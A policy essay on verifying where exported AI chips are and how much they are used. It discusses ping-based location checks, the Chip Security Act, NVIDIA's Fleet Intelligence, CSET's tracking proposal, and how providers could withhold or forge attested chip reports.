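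The method works better for telling distant countries apart than for sites near a border. If a licensed site is 150 kilometres from a border, a server right beside it would need a reply within one millisecond, including the time to sign, to show that the chip hasn't crossed. That limit assumes signals travel at the speed of light. GPS would be more precise in principle, but its signals don't get through data-center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer notes. One advantage of the method's imprecision is that the operator doesn't have to reveal the chip's exact address.

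Estimates of the cost don't agree very well. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts a software-only system at under $1 million over several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The cheaper plan may cover fewer places or use existing servers. A demonstration on H100s used servers in Google's cloud, but a regulator that did the same would rely on one cloud provider to help check the others.

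### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to put such checks into US law is the Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

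*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", such as a country under a US arms embargo. The department would have 210 days to report its plans to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to issue the final ones.

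The department could choose among several methods:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the department considers reliable
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server, which the text calls "ping-based location verification"
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

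The text uses the word "attestations" for company statements that no chip has signed. The department could vary the requirements by region and company. For example, an American hyperscaler might satisfy the law with a statement about its chips, while a small cloud company in Malaysia might have to answer pings.

The text says that the final rule "may" require companies to inform BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. The department would decide during the rulemaking which companies have this duty, and they would get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting. The version that the committee passed in March made the duty compulsory, as a passage quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) shows.

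BIS would therefore hear from companies, mainly when something had gone wrong, and would not automatically receive any chip's signature. A separate provision, closer to the direct route, lets the department verify a chip's ownership and location itself and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. That power is optional too. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, wants the record to be compulsory. She also objects to "periodic" audits, because an operator that knows when the auditors are coming can move things out beforehand.

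The amendment doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, and it doesn't address how much work a chip has done. Even if a version became law, a regulator would need another way to check domestic training runs.

The House passed its defense bill on July 22, 2026, by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled, MeriTalk reported. On December 8, a senior House Republican released a new text of more than 4,000 pages, which the House could vote on that same week. The new text would require businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. They don't name the Chip Security Act or say which methods the text allows. They also cite a former White House official who says the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

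### "Potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes NVIDIA, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account of NVIDIA's view in November. He said that when he raised the technical measures with NVIDIA's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

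Rep. Foster's claim that NVIDIA told him it could implement chip tracking is based on his memory of private conversations about his own bill. He says NVIDIA never put anything in writing, and the company didn't respond when the magazine Bot Mutiny asked it to confirm his account. A month earlier, the magazine had asked whether Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service, could be used to prevent smuggling. According to the magazine's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), NVIDIA avoided the question and replied that diversion was insignificant.

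The software NVIDIA has built is better evidence. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* cites unnamed sources who said the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip is in. The software used time delays and the GPU's confidential-computing features, and installing it would be optional for customers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the act, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

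On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA went further and announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds (smaller providers that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the service now covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and that BIS uses the records in its audits. This is hard to reconcile with the view that tracking is infeasible. But an operator's enrolment of its machines at a site is weaker evidence than a timed reply to a server that the operator doesn't control, and NVIDIA's announcement doesn't show whether timed replies would work everywhere.

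The trade groups make a stronger point when they call the approach "untested". In July 2025 they asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress passed anything. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, since the groups want proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that would supply it. Still, a demonstration on a few H100s with a willing operator mostly shows that the chip can respond. It doesn't show how often compliant chips would fail across thousands of sites, or how well the system would resist an operator trying to defeat it. A trial on chips bound for high-risk destinations would provide much of this evidence, and IAPS recommended that chipmakers start with such chips.

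### Running it in practice

Some data centers have no outside connection, often for security reasons, so their chips can't answer a remote challenge. For these sites, the Center for AI Safety points to the act's on-site audits. An inspector could also bring a landmark server and run the same challenge over the local network. For records of use, the chips could store signed logs for later collection, much as in Shavit's scheme. A stored log can't prove where the chip was when it made the entry, because no server was timing the chip's replies.

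Firmware is less of an obstacle to verifying location than to measuring usage. Critics of the original bill, which gave the industry 180 days, argued that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Transformer quotes James Petrie, a compute-security researcher at the Future of Life Institute, replying that NVIDIA's processors already contain the necessary key. A software rollout could take as little as six months, by one IAPS estimate. Huizenga's amendment allows a year and doesn't direct the department to require physical changes to hardware. A trustworthy usage meter, by contrast, would probably need years of hardware work.

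Operators also have to install the update, and one that plans to resell its chips in China has no reason to. The regulator could not tell a chip with old firmware from one that has gone missing. The chipmaker could ship new chips with the function already active and make updates a condition of support for existing ones. This would not cover chips that smugglers have already moved, although if the registry listed them, the regulator would at least have a record that they had not reported.

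A regulator could easily handle the computing for such a system. If it challenged a million chips once a day, it would have to check about 12 signatures a second, which an ordinary server can do. Following up the failures would be much harder. If one chip in a thousand missed its daily check because of maintenance or a network fault, the regulator would have 1,000 cases a day to investigate.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the act would add work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. They would write rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. If they also handled 1,000 failed checks a day, each would have 100 a day. The estimate makes sense for a law that has companies run the checks and report the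 failures. A regulator that checked chips directly would need more staff, or would have to challenge a sample of chips and wait for repeated failures before opening a case.

The last objection is that attackers could target any function that outsiders can reach, and foreign customers may suspect that the function does more than its makers admit. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over claims that it had mature technology to track and remotely disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). NVIDIA denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors. Fear of surveillance and the risk of sabotage could each push buyers toward other suppliers.

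The risk depends heavily on what the function can do. A chip that only signs a nonce and returns a report accepts no other commands, and NVIDIA's chips already do this for whoever runs the host software. Encrypting the reply adds code that could have flaws, which an attacker might use to read reports or crash the function. Careful design would keep the function separate from the customer's work. Huizenga's amendment stays within these limits, since it doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or anything else that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

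Foster wants to go further. Reuters reported in May 2025 that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting, and in November 2026 he said he would introduce legislation in the new year to require a valid licence before an advanced GPU could connect. Such a chip would have to enforce a remote authority's licensing decisions. An attacker who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences to smuggled chips, and one who took its servers offline could, depending on the design, stop legitimate chips from working.

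## The case for dividing the work with chipmakers and independent verifiers

A regulator that relies only on the provider has to trust what it says about the chips, but querying the chips directly doesn't reveal who rents them. When the work is divided, the chip signs facts about the hardware, the provider signs a statement about its customers, and an independent body checks one against the other and passes a result to the regulator. Supporters argue that no single company should collect, check and report the evidence, because nobody else would then be able to catch its errors or lies.

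### Who signs what

Under this arrangement, each party signs only what it can observe for itself.

| Fact | Who signs it | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's model, identifier and firmware | The chip | The chipmaker's certificates and reference values |
| A chip's rough location | The chip signs a reply, and a landmark server signs the time it took | The site listed in the chip registry |
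| Who rents the chip, and when | The provider | Contracts, invoices and company registers |
| Which chips exist and who first bought them | The chipmaker | The chips that answer |

Suppose a Malaysian data center has 2,000 GPUs and rents 600 of them to a Singapore company for a month. The verifier sends a nonce to every GPU and gets 2,000 signed reports back. The provider signs a statement with the customer's legal name, its ultimate parent, the dates and the identifiers of the 600 GPUs. The verifier checks that all 600 identifiers appear among the 2,000 reports and looks up the parent company. It then tells the regulator either that the site passed or what didn't match.

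The identifiers connect the provider's statement to real machines. If the Singapore company actually had 1,000 GPUs, the provider could leave 400 of them out of its statement, but the verifier would see 400 working GPUs with no customer and could ask about them. The provider might answer that they were idle. A signed usage counter would show whether that was true, but until chips have one, the verifier would have to check invoices or power records.

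The provider should also sign a hash of the chip reports that its statement refers to. Otherwise it could later claim that the statement described a different set of machines.

### CSET's proposal for tracking exported chips

The proposals closest to this arrangement deal with the location of exported chips. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that policymakers could choose from and put in place in about a year. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, in which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen narrowed the choice and recommended who should do each job.

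In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Feldgoise, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise explains that chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and someone could divert it at each sale. BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas inspections. These methods have caught some smugglers, but Feldgoise considers them insufficient.

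CSET judged each method of locating chips by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and three kinds of automatic geolocation. One kind uses GPS, another estimates a chip's position from the networks it connects to, and the third, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, times the chip's reply to a trusted server.

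Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. CSET found every other method too weak on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. An operator could cheat in a video inspection, for example, because it may be doing the filming.

The team compared the two remaining methods, timed replies and physical inspections, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and modeling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. This strongly supports timed replies across the conditions the team chose, although a mistaken assumption shared by all the scenarios would affect every result.

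Timed replies also become cheaper per chip as the number of chips grows, because the same servers can check more of them. IAPS estimates that new landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip annually if a million chips took part. That excludes the cost of investigating failures. Inspectors, by contrast, have to travel to each site and return for each new check.

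CSET therefore recommends a centralized system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up on its leads. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results. CSET wants an outside operator because chipmakers and cloud companies could have conflicts of interest. A chipmaker would be checking its own customers, and a cloud company might be checking its competitors or itself.

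The system would start with a trial period in which each responsible company could choose its own method, as long as it met the four criteria. BIS could then require whichever method had worked best, or continue to let companies choose. The trial would also help address the industry's complaint that location checks are untested.

CSET also wants one entity to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, checking that it is there and reporting when it isn't. That entity could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, and its duty would continue "even if the chip changes hands multiple times". If the duty passed to each new owner instead, it could fall to a smuggler, who would have little reason to report the chips missing.

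### What location checks would miss

CSET expects such a system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and to help enforcement by generating leads for investigators and forcing smugglers to spend money on evading it. But Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen stress that the methods have significant shortcomings, which they believe others have largely overlooked.

One limitation of location checks is their precision, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The checks therefore could not distinguish a licensed data center from a warehouse across town.

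The benefit is also hard to estimate, because nobody knows how much smuggling there is. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of it remains hidden. The true total is twice the known amount if 50% is hidden and ten times if 90% is. A system that caught the same share of diverted chips either way would catch five times as many in the second case, for roughly the same money. Feldgoise also thinks we can't know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

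Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also objects that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might run regional services for a US company, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, but it also supports the split route, in which the provider's signed statement about its customers would supply the context. The same article calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale. CSET's cost analysis suggests otherwise, but it considers repeated checks rather than continuous tracking.

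### Fleet Intelligence, the nearest working case

In NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, the operator's machines supply the evidence, NVIDIA checks it, and BIS can see the results. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the agent that operators install, so they can see what it collects. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration* guide, the agent by default sends health readings every minute, runs its inventory every hour and attests once a day. An operator can set it to attest as often as every five minutes.

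The attestation uses technology NVIDIA built for confidential computing. When an operator enrolls a machine, the agent also stores an NVIDIA address for nonces, according to NVIDIA's *Usage* guide. NVIDIA therefore seems to supply the nonces itself.

NVIDIA receives the GPUs' signed measurements along with unsigned readings from the GPUs, the host machine and the network. It also gathers anonymous data about faults across all its customers and plans to use it to predict failures. The customer gets a dashboard, alerts and reports about its own machines.

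The source of the location data is less clear. NVIDIA's *Inventory* guide explains that the operator can write a "compute zone" label for each machine, which the agent passes to NVIDIA. The operator can change this label later. NVIDIA has also demonstrated location estimates based on time delays. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report that these estimates are about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list one location field for the machine and another for the zone, but don't explain how the service fills in either. An auditor would need to know whether a location came from a measurement or from the operator.

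In November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which it described as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. By that description, the customer shows the records to BIS and NVIDIA doesn't send BIS a feed, which resembles the passport model.

The customer could show a signed inventory report as the record. The customer downloads a spreadsheet signed by NVIDIA, and anyone with NVIDIA's public key can check it using a free tool. According to NVIDIA, a successful check proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the labels the operator typed are true.

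The customer can also choose which machines go into the report by filtering by time range, compute zone, node group or tag. An operator could therefore download a validly signed report that leaves out one of its sites. An auditor should insist on an unfiltered report, or get access to the service and download the report directly.

Until the announcement, joining was voluntary for operators. Early users included Lambda and IREN, two established cloud companies. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is evidence that it works on a large scale, but a regulator can learn little from this about the operators most likely to smuggle chips.

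The new requirement should reach more of those operators. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects NVIDIA's compliance measures to matter particularly for partners doing business in Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. But Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA gave no start date. NVIDIA also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after shipment to confirm that its products were in locations the rules allow.

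### Switching the agent off

The operator can stop the agent like any other service on the machine, or "unenroll" the machine, which deletes the agent's credentials and NVIDIA's addresses so that the agent sends nothing more until somebody enrolls the machine again. A separate setting turns off attestation but leaves the other readings running. NVIDIA's *Architecture* guide lists sending data to a remote service as optional.

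NVIDIA's instructions don't describe any effect on the GPU, which presumably keeps working as before. This fits NVIDIA's original announcement, which said the software cannot modify GPU configurations. NVIDIA therefore couldn't shut down a GPU it traced to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

Switching the agent off leaves a trace. The dashboard shows when NVIDIA's service last heard from the machine and what share of the operator's machines have been online over the past ten days. Operators can have the service remove machines that stay offline, but NVIDIA keeps a list of automatic removals, and removed machines still appear in inventory reports. According to NVIDIA's reference for programmers, those reports show when each machine was enrolled and, if applicable, removed. If an operator turned off only attestation,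 the machine would still appear online, but the time of its last integrity check would stop updating.

An auditor could use these records to ask why 50 machines stopped reporting in the same week. The explanation may be innocent, since NVIDIA tells operators to unenroll machines that they are retiring or whose connection they are troubleshooting. The auditor would also have to ask before the data is deleted. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers decide how long the service keeps their data, and the default is 365 days, whereas US export rules generally require transaction records to be kept for five years.

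NVIDIA's announcement of the requirement doesn't include a penalty for switching the agent off, but the company has commercial ways to enforce it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join NVIDIA's monitoring program to qualify as official partners. Losing that status would hurt a company that wants to keep buying from NVIDIA much more than a shell company that plans to resell one shipment and disappear.

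Such a company might never install the agent, and then there would be no "last seen" time to raise suspicion. To notice that the chips were missing, NVIDIA or a regulator would have to compare the enrolled machines with sales records. Because chips often pass through several companies, even NVIDIA's records may not identify the final buyer. A chip registry would help to identify that buyer.

### A verifier that sells the chips

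Fleet Intelligence doesn't have an independent verifier. NVIDIA makes the chips, checks the evidence they produce, runs the service and signs the reports. It also earns money on every chip it sells, including those that smugglers later move to China. Strict checks could drive away customers, and a public finding that thousands of its chips had gone missing could lead to tighter export controls.

NVIDIA also has reasons to be strict. The US government can restrict its exports, and Congress can impose tracking rules that NVIDIA likes less than its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, reports that NVIDIA announced the changes a day before its chief executive was due to face lawmakers, and that Bloomberg described them as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The timing suggests that political pressure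 works on NVIDIA, and that a voluntary program could weaken once the pressure eases.

NVIDIA's public position on feasibility is another reason for caution. According to Bot Mutiny, the private statements Representative Foster recalls from NVIDIA went further than anything the company had said in public. If his memory is accurate, lawmakers were debating a technical question without a clear answer from the company best placed to give one.

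Yet a reporting system needs the chipmaker. Only NVIDIA can certify its chips' keys and publish the correct values for its firmware, and it knows who first bought each chip. The conflict of interest is less serious when others can repeat the work. An outside verifier with NVIDIA's certificates and reference values can recheck a signature, and a second landmark server can repeat a timing test. The conflict matters more for judgments, such as whether a machine that has stopped reporting is under repair or on its way to China, and how long to wait before telling the government. CSET's proposal would allow a chip designer to hold the reporting duty, but it recommends a separate operator for the servers, which would at least keep the chipmaker from controlling the measurements.

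### Cost, outages and attacks

A third party adds another service that can fail. Suppose a check needs the provider's network, the chipmaker's verifier and the independent verifier, and each works 99.5% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three will be working about 98.5% of the time (0.995³). With 10,000 chips checked once a day at scattered times, about 150 checks would fail on an average day even with nothing wrong with the chips. Most would pass if retried later, but the rules would have to allow time for that.

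The independent verifier would also be an attractive target for smugglers and foreign intelligence services, because it would hold a list of where advanced chips are and who operates them. If attackers stole its signing key, they could issue false passes. The verifier could limit the damage from a data breach by collecting only what it needs, such as identifiers and reply times, and not the detailed readings that NVIDIA receives.

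A smaller difficulty arises when a key is compromised and NVIDIA tells customers to download their reports again under the new key and send the new copies to anyone who relies on them. An auditor whose old copy fails the check should ask the customer for a new one before concluding that the old one is forged. The auditor then depends on the cooperation of the company being audited, at least until the new copy arrives.

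A verifier's independence also depends on who pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and could switch agencies if they didn't like a rating. A verifier that competed for cloud providers' business would be under similar pressure to please them. BIS certification would help if BIS tested the verifier's work and withdrew certification for poor checks. Paying the verifier from a common fee on chip sales would be safer than letting each provider choose and pay its own.

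### Who answers for a missing chip

Suppose a GPU in Malaysia stops responding. The provider says it returned the server to a distributor for repair, but the distributor has no record of it. NVIDIA's service shows when the machine was last online. The independent verifier reports a missed check but has no power to enter the provider's or the distributor's building. Each party can say it did its part even though nobody has found the GPU.

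CSET's single responsible entity would address this problem. Several organizations could supply evidence, but one of them would have to know where the GPU should be and report it missing. BIS has the legal powers to do this and doesn't sell chips, but it would need more staff. A chip designer would start with the best sales records but also have the strongest conflict of interest. A third party would avoid that conflict but would need every resale reported to it. If it also ran the servers, the same organization would again do both the checking and the reporting, although it wouldn't sell or rent the chips.

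The Center for AI Safety defends the Chip Security Act's different division of the work, in which companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The government would not receive a continuous feed of location data, but a company with a commercial interest would decide which evidence was credible enough to report. Under CSET's plan, a third party would at least hold the same measurements, so an investigator could later check whether the company had ignored a warning.

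Even CSET's single entity would be responsible only for verifying the chip's location. It couldn't confirm from a timed reply who had been renting the GPU, so the provider would still be accountable for its signed statement about the customer.

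## Whether a provider can alter, withhold or forge attested evidence

On every route, the provider's staff run the building, the servers and the network that the evidence crosses. They might alter a report after the chip has signed it, withhold it, or forge one that the chip never made. The claim that signatures keep a provider honest is about altering reports, and the objection that a provider controls what the regulator sees is about withholding them, but arguments about the routes often treat all three as a single power.

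### Altering a report

A provider can't alter a signed report unnoticed, because the chip signs a hash of the report and any change means the signature no longer matches. To pass off an altered report as genuine, the provider would need the chip's private key or a different report with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a report for the hash functions now in use. This protection works whichever route the report takes, as long as someone other than the provider checks the signatures.

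A provider might also interfere with the data before the chip signs it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if someone has corrupted the input to a secure module, nobody can trust the output, even when the module works correctly. For example, users can reset the performance counters on today's chips, so a chip that signed a usage reading could put a valid signature on a count of zero. A meter meant for regulators would need counters that the operator can't reset.

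Software measurements can be incomplete in a similar way. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out settings that the launch measurement didn't cover. If a setting that affects a program's behavior isn't part of the hash, two machines can behave differently but produce the same measurement.

### 1,500 chips and 700 reports

Withholding evidence is much easier. For example, the US remote-access rule has a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives NVIDIA's H200 a TPP of 15,832, and the main server version of the H100 has the same peak speed. At that figure, 757 H100s total 11,984,824 TPP, which is under the threshold, and adding one more crosses it.

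Suppose a provider rents 1,500 H100s to one Chinese-owned customer without a licence and claims to be under the threshold. The rule doesn't require chip signatures, but suppose BIS requests them to check the claim. The provider sends reports from only 700 chips.

| | H100s | TPP | Compared with 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented to the customer | 1,500 | 23,748,000 | Almost double |
| Reported | 700 | 11,082,400 | Under |
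| Withheld | 800 | 12,665,600 | Over |

BIS checks all 700 reports. Every certificate leads back to NVIDIA, every nonce matches and every measurement has the right value. The reports are true, but the total is false because the provider told one lie, which no chip signed, that the customer has no other chips.

A provider can withhold some signed reports and pass on the rest, which O'Gara and colleagues call selective reporting. Gloria Z likewise separates the accuracy of a company's declarations from their completeness, defined as an upper limit on how much computing they leave out. Signatures support accuracy but can't establish that limit, because removing one signed report doesn't affect the others.

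The number of chips in the example is realistic. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between the British neocloud Nscale and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company ByteDance for chips in a Norwegian data center. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold and 2,000 come to about six times the threshold. The deal predates the rule, but a provider with the same contract today could appear to be under the threshold by sending only 300 valid reports.

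A chip can also report on time while doing undeclared work. Gloria Z points out that an attestation may cover only one confidential virtual machine, while the hypervisor starts a second one that runs something else. Her rough example is a data center with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. One percent of that capacity would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The signed reports could still make every GPU look fully occupied with permitted work.

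### How many reports to expect

A regulator that sets the nonces itself will notice when a chip doesn't respond, and a short deadline makes this check stricter. A chip being shipped to another country can't respond within, say, ten minutes, but if the provider has a month, it might be able to retrieve the chip in time. However, the regulator can challenge only the chips it knows about, and in the example it doesn't know about the other 800.

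Counters can expose gaps in the reports from a single chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe monotonic counters, which can only count up and do not reset when the power is off. If a chip used one to number its reports, an auditor who received reports 41, 42 and 45 would know that two were missing.

A usage meter built on such a counter would be even better, because its running total would include work done between reports. An H100 running at 40% of peak speed performs about 10²¹ operations in 30 days. If the provider withheld every report from June, the first reading in July would still be about 10²¹ higher than the last in May. The regulator would know how much work the chip had done in June, but not when or for whom.

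Such a meter is hard to build because the chip has to keep the total in flash memory, which is slow to write and wears out with frequent use. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the value about once an hour and adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value if someone cuts the power. Without the capacitor, a power cut could erase up to an hour of recorded work.

Hash-linked records make it harder to remove or rewrite an entry later, because each new report includes a hash of the one before it. If the provider deletes report 43, the hash in report 44 no longer matches the report that now comes before it. The method also works for records that no chip signs, such as the provider's log of which customer had which chips. A provider that sends the regulator the latest hash every day can't rewrite last month's log undetected. It can still make a false entry when it first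 records something, or keep a second log that it never discloses.

Counters and hash links can reveal missing reports only from chips that have reported at least once. To detect chips that have never reported, the regulator needs a count from a source other than the provider, which could be a chip registry. If the registry lists 1,500 H100s at the provider's address and only 700 report, the regulator has the identifiers of the 800 that didn't. O'Gara and colleagues recommend storing each chip's public key in a registry so that a verifier can match each signature to an ownership record.

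A registry that relies on owners to list their own chips would have the same problem, since a dishonest provider would register only 700. A better starting point is the chipmaker, which certifies each chip's key during manufacturing and so should be able to list every chip that could respond to an attestation request. The regulator would then expect to find each of those chips in some company's account. If the provider had bought its 800 extra H100s from a smuggler, they would be missing from the account of whoever last held them legally.

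Many chips would already be missing when the registry opened. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power) to China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. An auditor who saw an old H100 on the unanswered list couldn't tell whether it had been smuggled to China, thrown away or installed in an undeclared rack. The registry would work much better for chips made after it opened. It would also need lists from every major chipmaker. Otherwise, a provider could report all its NVIDIA chips and do the hidden work on another company's chips.

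### Random challenges

With a good list, the regulator can challenge a random sample of chips, much as inspectors would in Shavit's scheme. If a fraction *f* of the chips on the list can't answer, and the regulator picks *k* chips at random, the chance that it misses all the hidden ones is:

(1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 5% of the chips are hidden and the regulator challenges 60, the chance that it misses every hidden chip is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the regulator needs roughly 3/*f* challenges, where *f* is the fraction of chips hidden, so it needs about 300 if 1% are hidden.

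The size of the fleet hardly affects the result, so 60 challenges work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 1,500. The list the regulator picks from matters much more. In the example, where 800 of the 1,500 chips are hidden, five random picks from a complete registry would miss all the hidden chips only about 2% of the time. If the regulator picked from the provider's own list, which contains only the other 700, it would miss them every time, however many picks it made.

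The formula also assumes that the provider can't predict the picks and that a hidden chip can't answer. The second assumption fails if a listed, connected chip is doing undeclared work. Then *f* must be the hidden share of all chip-time, and each challenge must test what the chip is doing at that moment.

Gloria Z suggests one such test, in which the verifier asks for a quick calculation using the model weights that the provider claims are in the GPU's memory. A GPU with something else in its memory couldn't load the weights in time. If 1% of chip-time went to undeclared work that displaced the declared model, 300 tests at random moments would have about a 95% chance of catching it. Ordinary attestation doesn't include this kind of test, and the test might miss a small hidden job that fits in memory beside the declared model.

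### What silence means

Some chips will be silent for innocent reasons, so the regulator needs to know how many failures are normal. O'Gara and colleagues call the failure rate in large clusters "non-negligible" but don't give a number. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 220 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about four a day. At the same rate, a group of 1,500 chips would have about 11 such interruptions in 30 days.

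Even if each of those 11 faults disabled a chip for the whole month, they would account for only about 174,000 TPP, or 1.5% of the threshold. Broken hardware therefore can't explain 800 silent chips, but it could easily explain 11, which would matter to a provider close to the threshold. For example, a provider with 750 working H100s and 11 silent ones is under the threshold if the silent ones are broken and over it if they are secretly in use.

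Meta's figures cover hardware faults in one training run. They don't show how often a remote challenge would fail, because a network fault or planned maintenance can stop a whole building from responding at once. The regulator would have to measure how often challenges normally fail at each kind of site.

Tracking which chips fail to respond over time would help the regulator tell broken chips from diverted ones, because technicians usually repair or replace a broken chip, whereas a diverted chip stays unresponsive. If a chip never responded, the regulator could ask to see it, or ask the chipmaker to confirm that the provider had returned it.

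A dishonest provider could also disguise hidden chips as routine failures. Because it runs the network, it could drop 5% of challenges at random for several months, until the regulator came to expect that rate, and then start hiding chips. To discourage this, the regulator could count every chip that failed to respond without explanation toward the threshold. This rule would be hard on the honest company with 750 working chips and 11 broken ones, which would have to document each breakdown or apply for a licence it didn't need.

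Deadlines don't help at offline sites, where months might pass between the first missing report and an inspector's visit to collect the stored logs.

### Forging a report

Forging a report requires a signing key that verifiers will accept. A forger can get one either by recovering it from a real chip or by having the chipmaker's certificate authority certify a key that doesn't belong to any chip. Gloria Z considers dependence on the chipmaker's keys the hardest part of the technology to accept, because whoever can certify a key can in principle produce valid reports without the hardware.

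Some cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, design their own AI chips. If such a company also certifies the keys on those chips, a regulator can't treat the chips' signatures as evidence independent of the provider unless an outside body controls the certification.

A more general problem is that the provider physically holds the chips. Since 2025, academic researchers have recovered attestation keys from server processors in machines they physically held. A key fused into a GPU may be harder to reach, but the finding still matters for compute reports because the CPU signs part of the evidence about a server.

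Chip vendors generally don't design their products to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Confidential computing should stop an administrator who controls all the software on a machine, but it relies on the data center's locks, cameras and staff checks to stop someone with laboratory equipment. That may be acceptable to a customer worried about a rogue technician, but not to a regulator worried about the data center's owner, who controls the locks and cameras. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the physical security of current devices isn't designed for untrusted operators or for use without inspections.

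The risk of physical key extraction depends on the opponent. Gloria Z regards it as "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty between rival governments. A commercial provider has fewer resources than a government and more to lose if an inspector finds a damaged server.

In the example of the 1,500 H100s, the provider can withhold 800 reports without forging anything. Forgery becomes useful once a registry exists and the regulator expects 1,500 answers. A provider that had sold 800 chips to a smuggler could use copies of the chips' keys to answer for them. If chips had usage meters with signed readings, the provider could also use the keys to sign false readings that made busy chips look idle.

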